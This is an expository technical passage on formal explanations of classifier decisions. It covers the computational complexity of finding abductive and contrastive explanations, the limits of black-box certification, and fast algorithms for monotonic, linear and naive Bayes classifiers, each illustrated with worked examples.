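The top row covers the test that the deletion algorithm needs. This test is easy for decision diagrams and perceptrons, so both have polynomial-time algorithms for finding an AXp. For neural networks, the test is as hard as for classifiers in general, because a ReLU network can reproduce any Boolean circuit.

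The bottom row matters for probabilistic explanations, which depend on the share of completions that receive the class. #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem, and its hardest members are at least as hard as any problem in NP. So it is easy to decide whether a perceptron gives every completion the same class, but hard to compute exactly how many completions receive class 1. Barceló and colleagues also prove that an efficient algorithm can approximate this number as closely as desired for perceptrons but, under standard assumptions, not for multilayer perceptrons.

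These classes are too coarse to distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, since the hardness results hold even for a small, fixed number of layers. Barceló and colleagues use a finer measure of complexity to show that finding the smallest change is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. Their result assumes that a certain hierarchy of complexity classes doesn't collapse, and it applies only to networks whose weights have few digits.

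Other researchers have since extended this kind of analysis to many more models. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) cites, for example, results on nearest-neighbour classifiers and on how the structure of a tree ensemble affects the computation needed to find an explanation.

These worst-case results matter more in practice for some families of classifiers than for others. Finding an AXp for a decision list is computationally hard in general, yet solvers do it very efficiently. But in a later survey, *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), Marques-Silva acknowledges that medium-sized and large neural networks have been a challenge since 2019. The complexity class doesn't predict this difference, so only experiments can show how large a model the solvers can handle.

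### Finding a smallest explanation

The deletion algorithm doesn't always find a smallest explanation. For the student with two routes to an A, it can return {Q, X} instead of {R}. Trying the features in every order would produce a smallest AXp, but n features have n! orders.

Marques-Silva describes a better method, which uses hitting sets. It keeps a list of sets, each of which every sufficient set must hit:

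1. Start with an empty list.
2. Find a smallest set M that shares a feature with every set on the list.
3. Run the worst-case query with M fixed. If no completion receives another class, return M.
4. Otherwise, take the counterexample, add the set of features in which it differs from the instance to the list, and go back to step 2.

Changing the features added in step 4 changes the class, so every sufficient set must contain at least one of them. M is a smallest set that hits every set on the list, so if M is sufficient, no smaller set is.

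For the same student, M is empty at first, and setting all marks to 0 gives a counterexample, so {Q, X, H, R} goes on the list. Suppose the algorithm tries {Q} next. With the other marks at 0, the score is only 3, so {X, H, R} joins the list. If it then tries {X} and {H}, both fail, which adds {Q, H, R} and {Q, X, R}. R is now the only single feature that hits all four sets, and {R} is sufficient, so the algorithm returns it after five queries.

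Larger problems can take far longer because finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard and the number of rounds can grow exponentially. The table gives the corresponding complexity classes. For neural networks, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. A problem is in Σ₂ᵖ if a nondeterministic algorithm could solve it in polynomial time when given the answer to any NP question in one step. Here, the algorithm must search for a small set and check every completion of each candidate.

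For decision diagrams, finding a smallest AXp is NP-complete, even though it is easy to test whether a given set of features is sufficient. Barceló and colleagues prove that this is already true of decision trees. The difficulty is therefore in choosing among the sets of features, and a faster test wouldn't remove it.

Even finding an explanation at most, say, twice as long as the smallest can be intractable. Bassan and colleagues show this for probabilistic explanations of a single prediction by a neural network or tree ensemble. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an explanation within any bounded factor of the smallest, even when the dataset contains only one example. Their theorem concerns explanations based on a dataset, so it doesn't settle how well an algorithm can approximate the smallest ordinary AXp.

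### What running the model can establish

So far, the solver could use the model's structure. Now suppose an auditor has only black-box access, so she can choose inputs and see their classes. She wants to certify that a set S is sufficient. If there are k binary features outside S, there are 2ᵏ completions, and she has to evaluate all of them if she has no other information about the model.

To see why, suppose she has evaluated every completion except one, and the classifier returned the instance's class c for all of them. These results fit both a classifier that returns c for the last completion, which makes S sufficient, and one that returns a different class, which makes S insufficient. The two classifiers can agree on every other input, including inputs that differ from the instance on S. So however cleverly she chooses her inputs, she can't tell the classifiers apart until she evaluates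 the last completion.

With 20 free features, certification takes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 evaluations. This is feasible for a fast model, but each additional free feature doubles the number. With 100 free features, a computer that evaluates a billion inputs per second would need about 40 trillion years. If a feature can take any real value, no finite number of evaluations is enough.

Random sampling doesn't solve this problem. If exactly one completion is an exception, evaluating a random half of the completions finds it only half of the time. But sampling can support a weaker conclusion. If at least 1% of completions were exceptions, 300 independent random samples would miss all of them less than 5% of the time. So 300 samples without an exception are good evidence that exceptions make up less than 1% of completions, however many free features there are. Probabilistic explanations and Anchor's rules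 rely on this kind of evidence.

Better sampling therefore can't guarantee that an Anchor rule holds for every completion. Any method that runs the model on only some of them can miss an exception, unless it uses other information about the model.

Unlike the hardness results for white-box access, this black-box limit would remain even if someone discovered a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem. It no longer applies once the auditor can inspect the model. She can see that no rule in the dolphin classifier mentions the beak, and can ignore that feature without evaluating the classifier.

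A guarantee that the model belongs to a restricted family can also remove the limit, if that family excludes the classifier with a single hidden exception. The guarantee has to come from how the model was built, because running the model can't generally confirm it. For example, a classifier that has returned the same class for every input tried so far may still have one exception that makes it non-monotonic.

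Promises other than monotonicity and linearity also work. Suppose the auditor knows that the model uses at most three of the 20 free features, but may use them in any way. If a counterexample exists, she can reset its unused features to the instance's values without changing its class, which leaves a counterexample that differs from the instance in at most three features. Only 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351 inputs, including the instance, fit that description, so she needs 1,351 evaluations instead of more than a million. Kelly and Chockler's claim is therefore partly right for black-box access. With many free features, certification needs some restriction on the model, but that restriction doesn't have to be monotonicity or linearity.

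## Monotonic classifiers: two evaluations replace a search

A classifier is monotonic if raising a feature value never lowers the class. An auditor who knows a model is monotonic can check whether a set of features is sufficient by running the model twice, even if 100 features are free and take real values. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues use this fact in their 2021 algorithms for finding AXps and CXps.

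### What monotonicity requires

The definition needs an order on the values of each feature and an order on the classes. For two inputs a and b, write a ≤ b if aᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every feature i. A classifier κ is monotonic if

a ≤ b → κ(a) ≼ κ(b)

where ≼ is the order of the classes. Each feature must also have a lowest and a highest value. The student-grade classifier meets these conditions. Its marks run from 0 to 10, its grades run from F to A, and a better mark never leads to a worse grade.

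A feature may also lower the class as its value rises, as long as it always does so. For example, more debt might always count against a loan applicant. Reversing the scale, so that less debt is a higher value, makes the classifier monotonic.

Monotonicity differs from upward closure, which every classifier has. The dolphin classifier, for example, isn't monotonic if length has its natural order. For an animal with no gills and few teeth, lengths 3, 4 and 5 give "dolphin", "not a dolphin" and "dolphin", so the class changes in both directions as length rises.

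### Why two evaluations are enough

Suppose the features in S are fixed at the instance's values and the others are free. Among all the completions, two are extreme:

- The lowest completion, v_L, gives every free feature its lowest value.
- The highest completion, v_U, gives every free feature its highest value.

Any other completion x agrees with both of them on S and lies between them on the free features, so v_L ≤ x ≤ v_U. Monotonicity then gives

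κ(v_L) ≼ κ(x) ≼ κ(v_U)

If the two extremes receive the same class, x receives it too. The instance is a completion, so this class is c, and S is sufficient. If the extremes receive different classes, at least one of them is not c, and S is not sufficient. Two evaluations therefore answer the worst-case query exactly.

### Finding both kinds of explanation for the student's grade

Marques-Silva and colleagues combine this test with the deletion algorithm and call the result findAXp. The student's marks are again (Q, X, H, R) = (10, 10, 5, 0), and the score is the larger of 0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H and R. A feature stays in the explanation if the two extremes get different grades once it is freed.

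| Feature freed | Lowest completion | Highest completion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | (0, 10, 5, 0): 6.5, C | (10, 10, 5, 0): 9.5, A | Q stays in the explanation |
| X | (10, 0, 5, 0): 3.5, E | (10, 10, 5, 0): 9.5, A | X stays in the explanation |
| H | (10, 10, 0, 0): 9, A | (10, 10, 10, 0): 10, A | H goes |
| R | (10, 10, 0, 0): 9, A | (10, 10, 10, 10): 10, A | R goes |

The result is {Q, X}, after eight evaluations. (The tables in the paper misprint a few of the intermediate points, but the explanations are correct.)

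The companion algorithm, findCXp, uses the same test to find a CXp, starting with every feature free. The extremes are then (0, 0, 0, 0), graded F, and (10, 10, 10, 10), graded A, so the grade can change. A feature is added to the explanation if fixing it would give both extremes the same grade.

| Feature fixed | Lowest completion | Highest completion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | (10, 0, 0, 0): 3, E | (10, 10, 10, 10): 10, A | Q stays fixed |
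| X | (10, 10, 0, 0): 9, A | (10, 10, 10, 10): 10, A | X joins the explanation |
| H | (10, 0, 5, 0): 3.5, E | (10, 10, 5, 10): 10, A | H stays fixed |
| R | (10, 0, 5, 0): 3.5, E | (10, 10, 5, 0): 9.5, A | R stays fixed |

This gives the CXp {X}. Trying the features in the reverse order gives the other one, {Q}.

Both algorithms run the classifier twice per feature. If the model has N features and one prediction takes time T, finding an explanation takes time proportional to N × T. The algorithms use only the model's predictions, so they work equally well for any monotonic model, whether it is a formula or a large neural network. Shih and colleagues' earlier method for monotonic Bayesian networks needed access to the model's internals and converted the network into a decision diagram, which could take exponential time and space.

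### Saving evaluations

If the instance is in the top class, the algorithm can skip the highest completion, because raising a feature's value can't change the class. The student has an A, so findAXp needs only the four evaluations in the "lowest completion" column of the first table. With two classes, every instance is in either the top or the bottom class, so one evaluation per feature is always enough.

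In the slides for their paper, Marques-Silva and colleagues give an example with two classes. A computer science master's course accepts applicants who meet all of these requirements:

- a degree in computer science, mathematics or electrical engineering
- an exam mark of at least 60, or at least one year of work experience
- classes in at least two of programming, algorithmics and operations research

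An accepted applicant has a computer science degree, an exam mark of 65, 18 months of work experience, and classes in programming and algorithmics. The algorithm can drop the other two degrees and operations research without running the model, since these features already have their lowest value. It then tries dropping each of the remaining five. Dropping the degree or either class leads to a rejection, so the algorithm keeps all three. With those three kept, either the exam mark or the work experience is enough for acceptance, so the algorithm drops whichever it tries first and keeps the other.

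If the explanation keeps the exam mark, it is {computer science degree, exam mark, programming, algorithmics}. By definition, this covers applicants with a mark of exactly 65. But the classifier is monotonic, so it also accepts every applicant with the same degree and classes and a higher mark. When the decision is the top class, we can read each value in an AXp as "at least this value". The explanation still doesn't show that 60 would have been enough.

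For a class in the middle, the algorithm has to check both the lowest and the highest possible score. Suppose a student has the marks (10, 8, 5, 0), which give a score of 3 + 4.8 + 0.5 = 8.3 and a B. If only Q and X are fixed, the lowest score is 7.8, still a B, but the highest is 10, an A, because the project mark R is free. The AXp is therefore {Q, X, R}. The missing project is part of the explanation because a good project would have earned the student an A.

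Testing features in blocks can save many more evaluations. In *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions*, Gupta and Manoj (2022) analyse such a search for models with yes/no features and two classes. If every input has a sufficient set of at most k of the n features, the search finds an AXp with roughly k × (log₂ n + 1) evaluations.

The AXp that the search finds also has at most k features, although the search makes no attempt to find a smallest one. To see why, let S be an AXp for an instance of class 1:

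1. Consider the input that has 1 for the features in S and 0 for all others. Since S is sufficient, this input also receives class 1.
2. By the definition of k, this input has a sufficient set with at most k features. Any feature in that set with the value 0 is unnecessary, because raising it can't lower the class. Without those features, the set lies inside S.
3. The original instance has the same values on this smaller set, so the set is sufficient for that instance too. But S is minimal, so the set must be S itself, and S has at most k features.

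The same argument works for class 0 with the values swapped.

In *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022), Blanc, Koch and colleagues trace the method with one evaluation per feature to a 1988 algorithm by Dana Angluin. They found a method whose number of evaluations grows with k⁸ log n, and proved that no algorithm can improve on k log n by more than a constant factor. A few months later, Gupta and Manoj's algorithm reached that limit, settling a question the paper had raised.

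Blanc and colleagues also proved that if the model can be any function, the number of evaluations grows at least as fast as 2ᵏ, even though every input has a short explanation. The same is true if the model is monotonic but the auditor only sees its output on randomly drawn inputs. She has to choose the extreme inputs herself, because data from ordinary use of the model may not contain them.

### When the classifier is not monotonic

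A classifier takes an image with two pixels, each dark (0) or bright (1), and returns 1 only when the left pixel is dark and the right one is bright. It returns 0 for the image (0, 0). The only AXp is {right}, because the class is always 0 when the right pixel is dark.

If findAXp tries the left pixel first, it makes a mistake:

1. It frees the left pixel. The extremes are (0, 0) and (1, 0), which both receive class 0, so it drops this pixel.
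2. It frees the right pixel as well. The extremes are now (0, 0) and (1, 1), which also both receive class 0, so it drops this pixel too.

The algorithm returns the empty set, which would mean that the classifier gives every image class 0. But the classifier gives class 1 to (0, 1), an image between the two extremes that the algorithm never evaluated. If the algorithm had tried the right pixel first, it would have returned the correct answer, {right}. The output doesn't show which of the two runs is correct.

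Reversing the scale of the left pixel repairs this case. If 1 means dark for the left pixel, the classifier returns 1 only when both values are 1, so it is monotonic. The instance becomes (1, 0). Freeing the left pixel gives the extremes (0, 0) and (1, 0), both of class 0, so the algorithm drops the left pixel. Freeing the right pixel as well gives (0, 0) and (1, 1), which now receive different classes, so the algorithm keeps the right pixel.

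Reversing a pixel's scale cannot make exclusive-or monotonic. This classifier returns 1 when exactly one of the two pixels is bright, so brightening the left pixel raises the class if the right pixel is dark and lowers it if the right pixel is bright. With both pixels free, the extremes are (0, 0) and (1, 1), which both receive class 0. Reversing one scale makes the extremes (0, 1) and (1, 0), which both receive class 1. Because the extremes agree in both cases, findCXp's first step would wrongly indicate that the class can never change. findAXp happens to give the correct answer here, {left, right}, because it frees one pixel at a time and its two evaluations cover both values of that pixel.

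The algorithms therefore depend on knowing that the model is monotonic. According to Shih and colleagues, deciding whether a Bayesian network classifier is monotonic is generally difficult, but becomes easy once the network is converted into a decision diagram. Choosing a type of model that is monotonic by design is more practical. The grade classifier, for instance, is monotonic because none of its weights are negative.

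Many models are monotonic in some features but not in others. Marques-Silva and colleagues left this case to future research and conjectured that tractable explanations require full monotonicity. But if only a few features are exceptions, a simple extension of the test still works. For every combination of values of the free exceptional features, the auditor evaluates the model twice, with the free monotonic features all at their lowest values and then all at their highest. Three exceptional yes/no features have at most eight combinations, so each query takes at most 16 evaluations, however many monotonic features the model has. Each additional yes/no exception doubles this limit.

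### Finding the smallest explanation

Finding a smallest AXp can remain hard for a monotonic classifier, even though testing a set of features is easy. Suppose an office approves an application if the documents prove both identity and address:

(passport ∨ driving licence) ∧ (driving licence ∨ utility bill)

This formula is a monotone CNF, meaning it joins clauses with "and" and contains no negations. The applicant has submitted all three documents. To test a set of documents, we evaluate the lowest completion, in which the other documents are missing. The formula is then true exactly when the set contains at least one document from each clause.

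The sufficient sets are therefore the sets that hit every clause, and the AXps are the minimal hitting sets, here {driving licence} and {passport, utility bill}. If findAXp tests the driving licence first, it drops that feature and returns the longer explanation.

The same reasoning works for every monotone CNF when all features are 1. A smallest AXp is a minimum hitting set of the clauses. Any collection of non-empty sets can serve as the clauses, and finding a minimum hitting set is NP-hard, so finding a smallest AXp is NP-hard too. The CXps are much easier to find, because changing the decision requires removing every document in some clause. They are the clauses themselves, apart from any clause that contains another.

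These clauses are visible only to someone who can look inside the model. With black-box access, Gupta and Manoj prove a limit that doesn't depend on whether P equals NP. Their classifier has n yes/no features and a secret set P of k features:

- If more than k features are 1, the class is 1.
- If fewer than k features are 1, the class is 0.
- If exactly k features are 1, the class is 1 only if they are the features in P.

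This classifier is monotonic. When all features are 1, any k + 1 of them are sufficient, but P is the only sufficient set of k features. Testing other sets of k features doesn't help identify which of the remaining sets is P. Gupta and Manoj show that, to find P with probability at least one half, any algorithm may need at least half as many evaluations as there are sets of k features.

With 40 features and k = 20, the search takes about 69 billion evaluations. The deletion algorithm takes 40 and finds an explanation with at most 21 features, so the search would shorten the explanation by only one feature.

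### Counting explanations

Finding one AXp is easy, but counting them all can be hard. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether an instance of a monotonic classifier with N features has more than N/2 AXps. The same holds for CXps.

Their proof turns any CNF formula into a monotonic classifier. Take this formula:

(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂)

Negations would break monotonicity, so the construction gives each negated variable its own feature. Let x₃ stand for ¬x₁ and x₄ for ¬x₂. The formula becomes

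(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₃ ∨ x₄)

In the original formula, x₁ and ¬x₁ can't both be true, but the new features x₁ and x₃ can both be 1. The classifier therefore returns 1 if the new formula is true, or if both features in at least one of the pairs {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₄} are 1.

For the instance with all features at 1, each of the two pairs is an AXp. Any other AXp must make the new formula true without containing a complete pair, so it never uses a variable and its negation together and therefore describes a solution of the original formula. The two other AXps in this example are {x₁, x₄}, which corresponds to the solution where x₁ is true and x₂ is false, and {x₂, x₃}, which corresponds to the solution where x₁ is false and x₂ is true.

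In general, a formula with m variables gives a classifier with N = 2m features and N/2 pairs. The instance has more than N/2 AXps exactly when the formula has a solution. The proof leaves out formulas with a literal that appears in every clause, since they are trivially satisfiable. An algorithm that produced the next AXp in polynomial time, or reported that none was left, would solve satisfiability after at most N/2 + 1 steps. Most computer scientists therefore expect no such algorithm exists.

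Monotonicity makes it easier to check whether a feature, such as gender, appears in any AXp. Marques-Silva describes a proof that this problem is in NP for every classifier with a polynomial-time test for sufficiency. The certificate is an AXp containing the feature, which an algorithm can verify by testing the whole set and then testing it with each member removed in turn. For random forests and neural networks, the same problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

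### Listing every explanation with a SAT solver

Marques-Silva and colleagues list all AXps and CXps by combining their two algorithms with a SAT solver. The solver's formula has one variable per feature, which records whether the feature is free or fixed. It doesn't describe the classifier at all. The procedure repeats these steps:

1. Ask the solver for a choice of free and fixed features that satisfies every clause so far. If there is none, stop.
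2. Evaluate the lowest and highest completions for this choice.
3. If they receive the same class, the fixed features are sufficient. Use findAXp to reduce them to an AXp, and add a clause that requires at least one feature of that AXp to be free.
4. If they receive different classes, the free features contain a CXp. Use findCXp to find one, and add a clause that requires at least one of its features to be fixed.

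The new clauses prevent the procedure from finding the same explanation twice. For the student who also scored 10 on the project, with the marks (10, 10, 5, 10), one possible run is:

| Free features | Lowest grade | Highest grade | Explanation found | New clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | A | A | AXp {R} | R is free |
| R | A | A | AXp {Q, X} | Q or X is free |
| Q, R | C | A | CXp {Q, R} | Q or R is fixed |
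| X, R | E | A | CXp {X, R} | X or R is fixed |

The first clause now requires R to be free, so the last two require Q and X to be fixed. But the second clause requires one of them to be free. No choice satisfies all four clauses, so the list is complete.

The procedure calls the solver once for each explanation and once more at the end, for five calls here. Each call solves a problem that is NP-complete in general, but the formulas are small for modern solvers. Marques-Silva and colleagues argue that the solver would hardly be a limitation even with hundreds of features and tens of thousands of explanations. If there are exponentially many explanations, however, no algorithm can list them all quickly.

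### Speed in practice

The researchers implemented these algorithms in a tool called MonoXP and used it for their comparison with Anchor. The two tools differed greatly in cost:

| | Bankruptcy Risk | PimaMono |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier calls, MonoXP | 24 | 16 |
| Classifier calls, Anchor | 1,217 | 2,967 |
| Time per explanation, MonoXP | 0.009 s | 1.8 s |
| Time per explanation, Anchor | 0.11 s | 11.2 s |

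MonoXP calls the classifier twice for each feature, and there are 12 features in Bankruptcy Risk and eight in PimaMono. Anchor made about 50 times as many calls on the first dataset and 185 times as many on the second, and many of its rules still failed on some input. MonoXP has an advantage in this comparison because Anchor doesn't use the models' monotonicity.

A second experiment tested MonoXP on a much slower model, a neural network for the Auto-MPG dataset on car fuel consumption. A tool called COMET corrects the network's outputs to make them monotonic. Listing all explanations took an average of 105.92 seconds per instance, of which the classifier took 105.90. Each instance had only 2.35 explanations on average, counting both kinds, so the experiment doesn't test how the procedure performs when there are thousands.

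### A machine-checked version

A program that computes formal explanations can still contain bugs. Hurault and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, therefore proved the algorithms for monotonic classifiers correct in Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They extracted a program from the proofs and used it to compute explanations, and they report that this approach scales. They also proved that the algorithms work for a larger family they call stable classifiers. *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (Contet, Defourné and Hurault, 2025) is about listing the explanations of monotonic classifiers.

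Users still have to establish that their model belongs to the family that the proof covers.

### Where people use monotonic models

Marques-Silva and colleagues describe monotonicity as a frequent requirement in practical applications of machine learning. It makes sense where people already know whether increasing each feature should raise or lower the prediction. For example, a better exam mark should not lead to a worse grade. Researchers have also used monotonicity constraints to make models fairer.

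Monotonicity restricts the function a model computes, and many kinds of model can meet this requirement. The researchers cite monotonic versions of decision trees, random forests, support vector machines, nearest-neighbour classifiers and neural networks. These fast algorithms can therefore be used on a neural network if it is monotonic.

Real data isn't always monotonic. The Bankruptcy Risk dataset, for example, is monotonic only if one instance is removed. When two cases contradict the expected order, a monotonic model must get at least one of them wrong. Most monotonic classifiers are also not publicly available, so the researchers could test only a few.

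## Linear and naive Bayes classifiers: sorting gives the smallest explanation

A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the feature values with a threshold. Because each feature contributes to the sum separately, an algorithm can find a smallest abductive explanation of a two-class decision by sorting one number per feature. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method and showed that it also works for naive Bayes classifiers, which multiply probabilities instead of adding weighted values. For monotonic classifiers in general, finding a smallest explanation is NP-hard.

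### The worst case for a sum

Write the score of an input x as

ν(x) = w₀ + g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

Here w₀ is a constant and gᵢ(xᵢ) is the contribution of feature i. In an ordinary linear classifier, gᵢ(xᵢ) is the weight times the value, wᵢxᵢ. For a feature with a few categories, gᵢ can be a table with one number per category. The classifier returns the positive class if ν(x) > 0 and the negative class otherwise. Suppose the instance v is positive. (The negative case is a mirror image.)

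To test whether a set S is sufficient, we need the lowest score that any completion can reach. The free features vary independently, and none of them affects what another contributes to the score. The score is therefore lowest when each free feature with a positive weight takes its lowest value and each one with a negative weight takes its highest.

Three quantities turn this into a simple condition:

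- The margin Γ = ν(v) is the instance's score.
- The loss δᵢ is how far the score falls if feature i moves from vᵢ to its worst value. It is never negative.
- The threshold Φ is the sum of all the losses minus Γ.

If every feature is free, the lowest possible score is Γ minus all the losses, which equals −Φ. Fixing feature i prevents its loss and so raises the lowest score by δᵢ. S is therefore sufficient exactly when

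Σ δᵢ (over i ∈ S) > Φ

For example, suppose a bank rates income, debt and years in the current job from 0 to 10, and approves a loan if this score is above 0:

score = 3 × income − 2 × debt + years − 10

An applicant with an income of 8, a debt of 2 and five years in the job scores 24 − 4 + 5 − 10 = 15. Income could fall to 0, debt could rise to 10 and years could fall to 0, so the losses are 24, 16 and 5. They add up to 45, so Φ = 45 − 15 = 30. The losses for income and debt total 40, which exceeds Φ, so these two features are sufficient. Income and years total only 29, and debt and years only 21, so {income, debt} is the only AXp.

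A loss depends on the applicant's own value as well as the weight, so the weights alone don't give this answer. For someone with an income of 5 and no debt, the losses are 15 for income and 20 for debt, so debt now matters more for the guarantee even though its weight is smaller.

The same numbers give the contrastive explanations. Changing the features in a set T can change the class exactly when their losses add up to at least Γ. For the first applicant, changing income or debt alone can change the class, since their losses of 24 and 16 are both above 15. Changing years alone cannot, so the CXps are {income} and {debt}.

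### Why sorting works

The algorithm sorts the features by loss, largest first, and adds them to S in that order until their combined loss exceeds Φ.

Suppose the algorithm stops after k features. The k − 1 largest losses then add up to at most Φ, since otherwise it would have stopped earlier. No set of fewer than k features has a larger total loss, so none is sufficient, and the algorithm's set is a smallest AXp. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) uses this argument. The original proof instead starts from any smallest explanation and swaps its features, one at a time, for the ones with the largest losses.

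Computing the losses takes time proportional to n, and sorting them takes time proportional to n log n (log-linear time). Adding the largest losses until their sum reaches Γ gives a smallest CXp in the same way.

Sorting works here only because every feature counts equally toward the size of the explanation. If the bank had to verify each listed value, and some cost more to verify than others, finding the cheapest explanation would be NP-hard. It would be a version of the knapsack problem, in which the chosen items must reach a required total at the lowest cost.

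Allowing exceptions also makes the problem harder. In *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025), Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute even the size of a smallest probabilistic explanation for a linear model, unless every counting problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time. The difficulty again comes from counting completions, which is hard for linear models even though finding the worst completion is easy.

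### Turning naive Bayes into a sum

A naive Bayes classifier starts with how common each class is and multiplies this by the probability of each observed feature value in that class. It is "naive" because it treats the features as independent of each other within a class. It returns the positive class if

P(+) × P(x₁|+) × … × P(xₙ|+) > P(−) × P(x₁|−) × … × P(xₙ|−)

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums and preserves the inequality. With everything moved to the left, the condition becomes

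log(P(+)/P(−)) + log(P(x₁|+)/P(x₁|−)) + … + log(P(xₙ|+)/P(xₙ|−)) > 0

The first term is the constant w₀, and each other term depends on a single feature, so this score has the form above. Zero has no logarithm, so Marques-Silva and colleagues replace the logarithm of a zero probability with a large negative number.

Their example predicts whether a radio listener is young or older from which of four stations the person likes. Only 10% of listeners are young, which gives w₀ = −2.19. One listener likes stations 1 and 3 but not stations 2 and 4:

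| Station | Answer | Probability if young | Probability if older | Contribution | Contribution of the opposite answer | Loss δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | likes | 0.95 | 0.03 | 3.46 | −2.97 | 6.43 |
| 2 | doesn't like | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.95 | −2.95 | 5.90 |
| 3 | likes | 0.02 | 0.34 | −2.83 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 4 | doesn't like | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.17 | −1.32 | 2.49 |

The constant and the four contributions add up to a margin of 2.56, so the classifier predicts "young". Station 3 has no loss because the listener's answer is already the worst one for that prediction. The losses add up to 14.82, so Φ = 14.82 − 2.56 = 12.26.

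In sorted order, the losses are 6.43 (station 1), 5.90 (station 2), 2.49 (station 4) and 0.00 (station 3). The first is below 12.26, but the first two add up to 12.33, so stations 1 and 2 are sufficient. (The table uses rounded values. Without rounding, the sum is 12.31, which is still above 12.26.)

We can check this without logarithms. If the answers for stations 1 and 2 are fixed, the worst completion is a listener who also likes both stations 3 and 4. The two products are then

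- young: 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.000361
- older: 0.90 × 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.34 × 0.75 = 0.000344

The prediction is still "young", but the classifier's probability for that class drops from about 93% for the original listener to about 51% for this completion. An AXp guarantees the predicted class but not its probability.

### What linearity adds to monotonicity

The bank's score falls as debt rises, but we can reverse that scale. If d = 10 − debt, the score becomes

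score = 3 × income + 2 × d + years − 30

All the weights are now positive, so the classifier is monotonic. The same step makes every two-class linear classifier monotonic. We can order the categories of a categorical feature by their contributions, so every two-class naive Bayes classifier is monotonic too. In the radio example, "likes" is the higher value for station 1 and the lower value for the other three. For two-class models, the words "or linear" after "monotonic" in Kelly and Chockler's claim are therefore redundant.

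Not every monotonic classifier is linear. Suppose an office requires proof of identity (a passport or a driving licence) and proof of address (a utility bill or a lease). If a linear classifier made these decisions, the weights of the passport and the bill would add up to more than some threshold, and so would the weights of the licence and the lease. The four weights would then add up to more than twice the threshold. But the office rejects someone who has only the passport and the licence, and someone who has only the bill and the lease, so the same four weights would also add up to at most twice the threshold, which is a contradiction.

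Linearity lets someone find a smallest explanation quickly only if they can see the weights or the scores. The monotonic classifier that Gupta and Manoj used for their black-box limit, which has a secret set of features, can be linear. Suppose it has 40 yes/no features, the 20 secret ones have a weight of 1.05 and the others have a weight of 1, and it returns class 1 if the weights of the features that equal 1 total more than 20.975. The secret features total 21, which is enough. Any other 20 features total at most 20.95, and any 21 features total at least 21. Someone who can see the weights can find the smallest explanation of the instance in which every feature is 1 by sorting 40 numbers, but Gupta and Manoj's limit still applies to anyone who can see only the classes.

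### Listing all explanations

Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that an algorithm can list all AXps of a two-class linear classifier with log-linear delay, so the wait for each new one grows no faster than n log n. Even producing the next AXp on a list can be computationally hard for monotonic classifiers.

Suppose four shareholders, A, B, C and D, have 5, 3, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion passes with more than 6 of the 12 votes. All four vote yes. Each loss is the shareholder's number of votes, and Φ is 6, so the AXps are the minimal groups that can pass the motion by themselves. The algorithm goes through the shareholders from the largest loss to the smallest and decides whether to include each one:

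1. Including A and B gives 8 votes, so {A, B} is an AXp.
2. Leaving out B and including C gives 7, so {A, C} is an AXp.
3. Leaving out B and C and including D also gives 7, so {A, D} is an AXp.
4. Leaving out A still leaves 7 votes in total, so {B, C, D} is an AXp.

Every set found this way is minimal. The total was still too low before the last shareholder was added, and that shareholder has the smallest loss in the set, so removing anyone else would lower the total by at least as much.

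The algorithm also abandons a branch as soon as the remaining votes can't bring the total above 6. For example, it never explores groups with neither A nor B, because C and D together have only 4 votes. Every branch it enters leads to at least one AXp, so it never searches for long without finding one. The complete list of AXps can still be exponentially long.

### More than two classes

A linear classifier with several classes usually computes one score per class and returns the class with the highest score. To guarantee class c, a set of features must keep the score of c above that of every rival class. The difference between two scores is itself a sum with one term per feature, so each rival r has its own losses δᵣᵢ and its own threshold Φᵣ. The set S is sufficient exactly when, for every rival r,

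Σ δᵣᵢ (over i ∈ S) > Φᵣ

If the classifier breaks ties in favor of c, the sum only has to reach Φᵣ. Testing a set requires computing one sum per rival, so the deletion algorithm still finds an AXp in polynomial time.

Linear and naive Bayes classifiers with three or more classes don't have to be monotonic. Suppose a classifier counts the keywords for sport, politics and science in an article and returns the topic with the highest count. Adding sport keywords can change the class from politics or science to sport, so in a monotonic classifier sport would have to come first or last in the order of classes. The same is true of politics and science, but only two classes can be at the ends of the order, so this classifier is not monotonic.

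Finding a smallest explanation is harder with several rival classes, because a feature that helps rule out one may not help rule out another. Suppose a different classifier assigns an article to sport because it contains the words "muscle", "race" and "goalkeeper". Without these words, politics and science would each score 2 points more than sport.

| Word | Loss against politics | Loss against science |
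|---|---|---|
| muscle | 5 | 0 |
| race | 0 | 5 |
| goalkeeper | 3 | 3 |

Both thresholds are 2. Sorting by the losses against politics selects "muscle", and sorting by the losses against science selects "race". These two words together form an AXp, but "goalkeeper" alone is sufficient.

No polynomial-time method can always avoid this mistake unless P = NP. The hitting-set argument for monotonic classifiers also proves this if each set gets its own rival class. Each rival class has a threshold of ½ and a loss of 1 for features in its set and 0 for all others.

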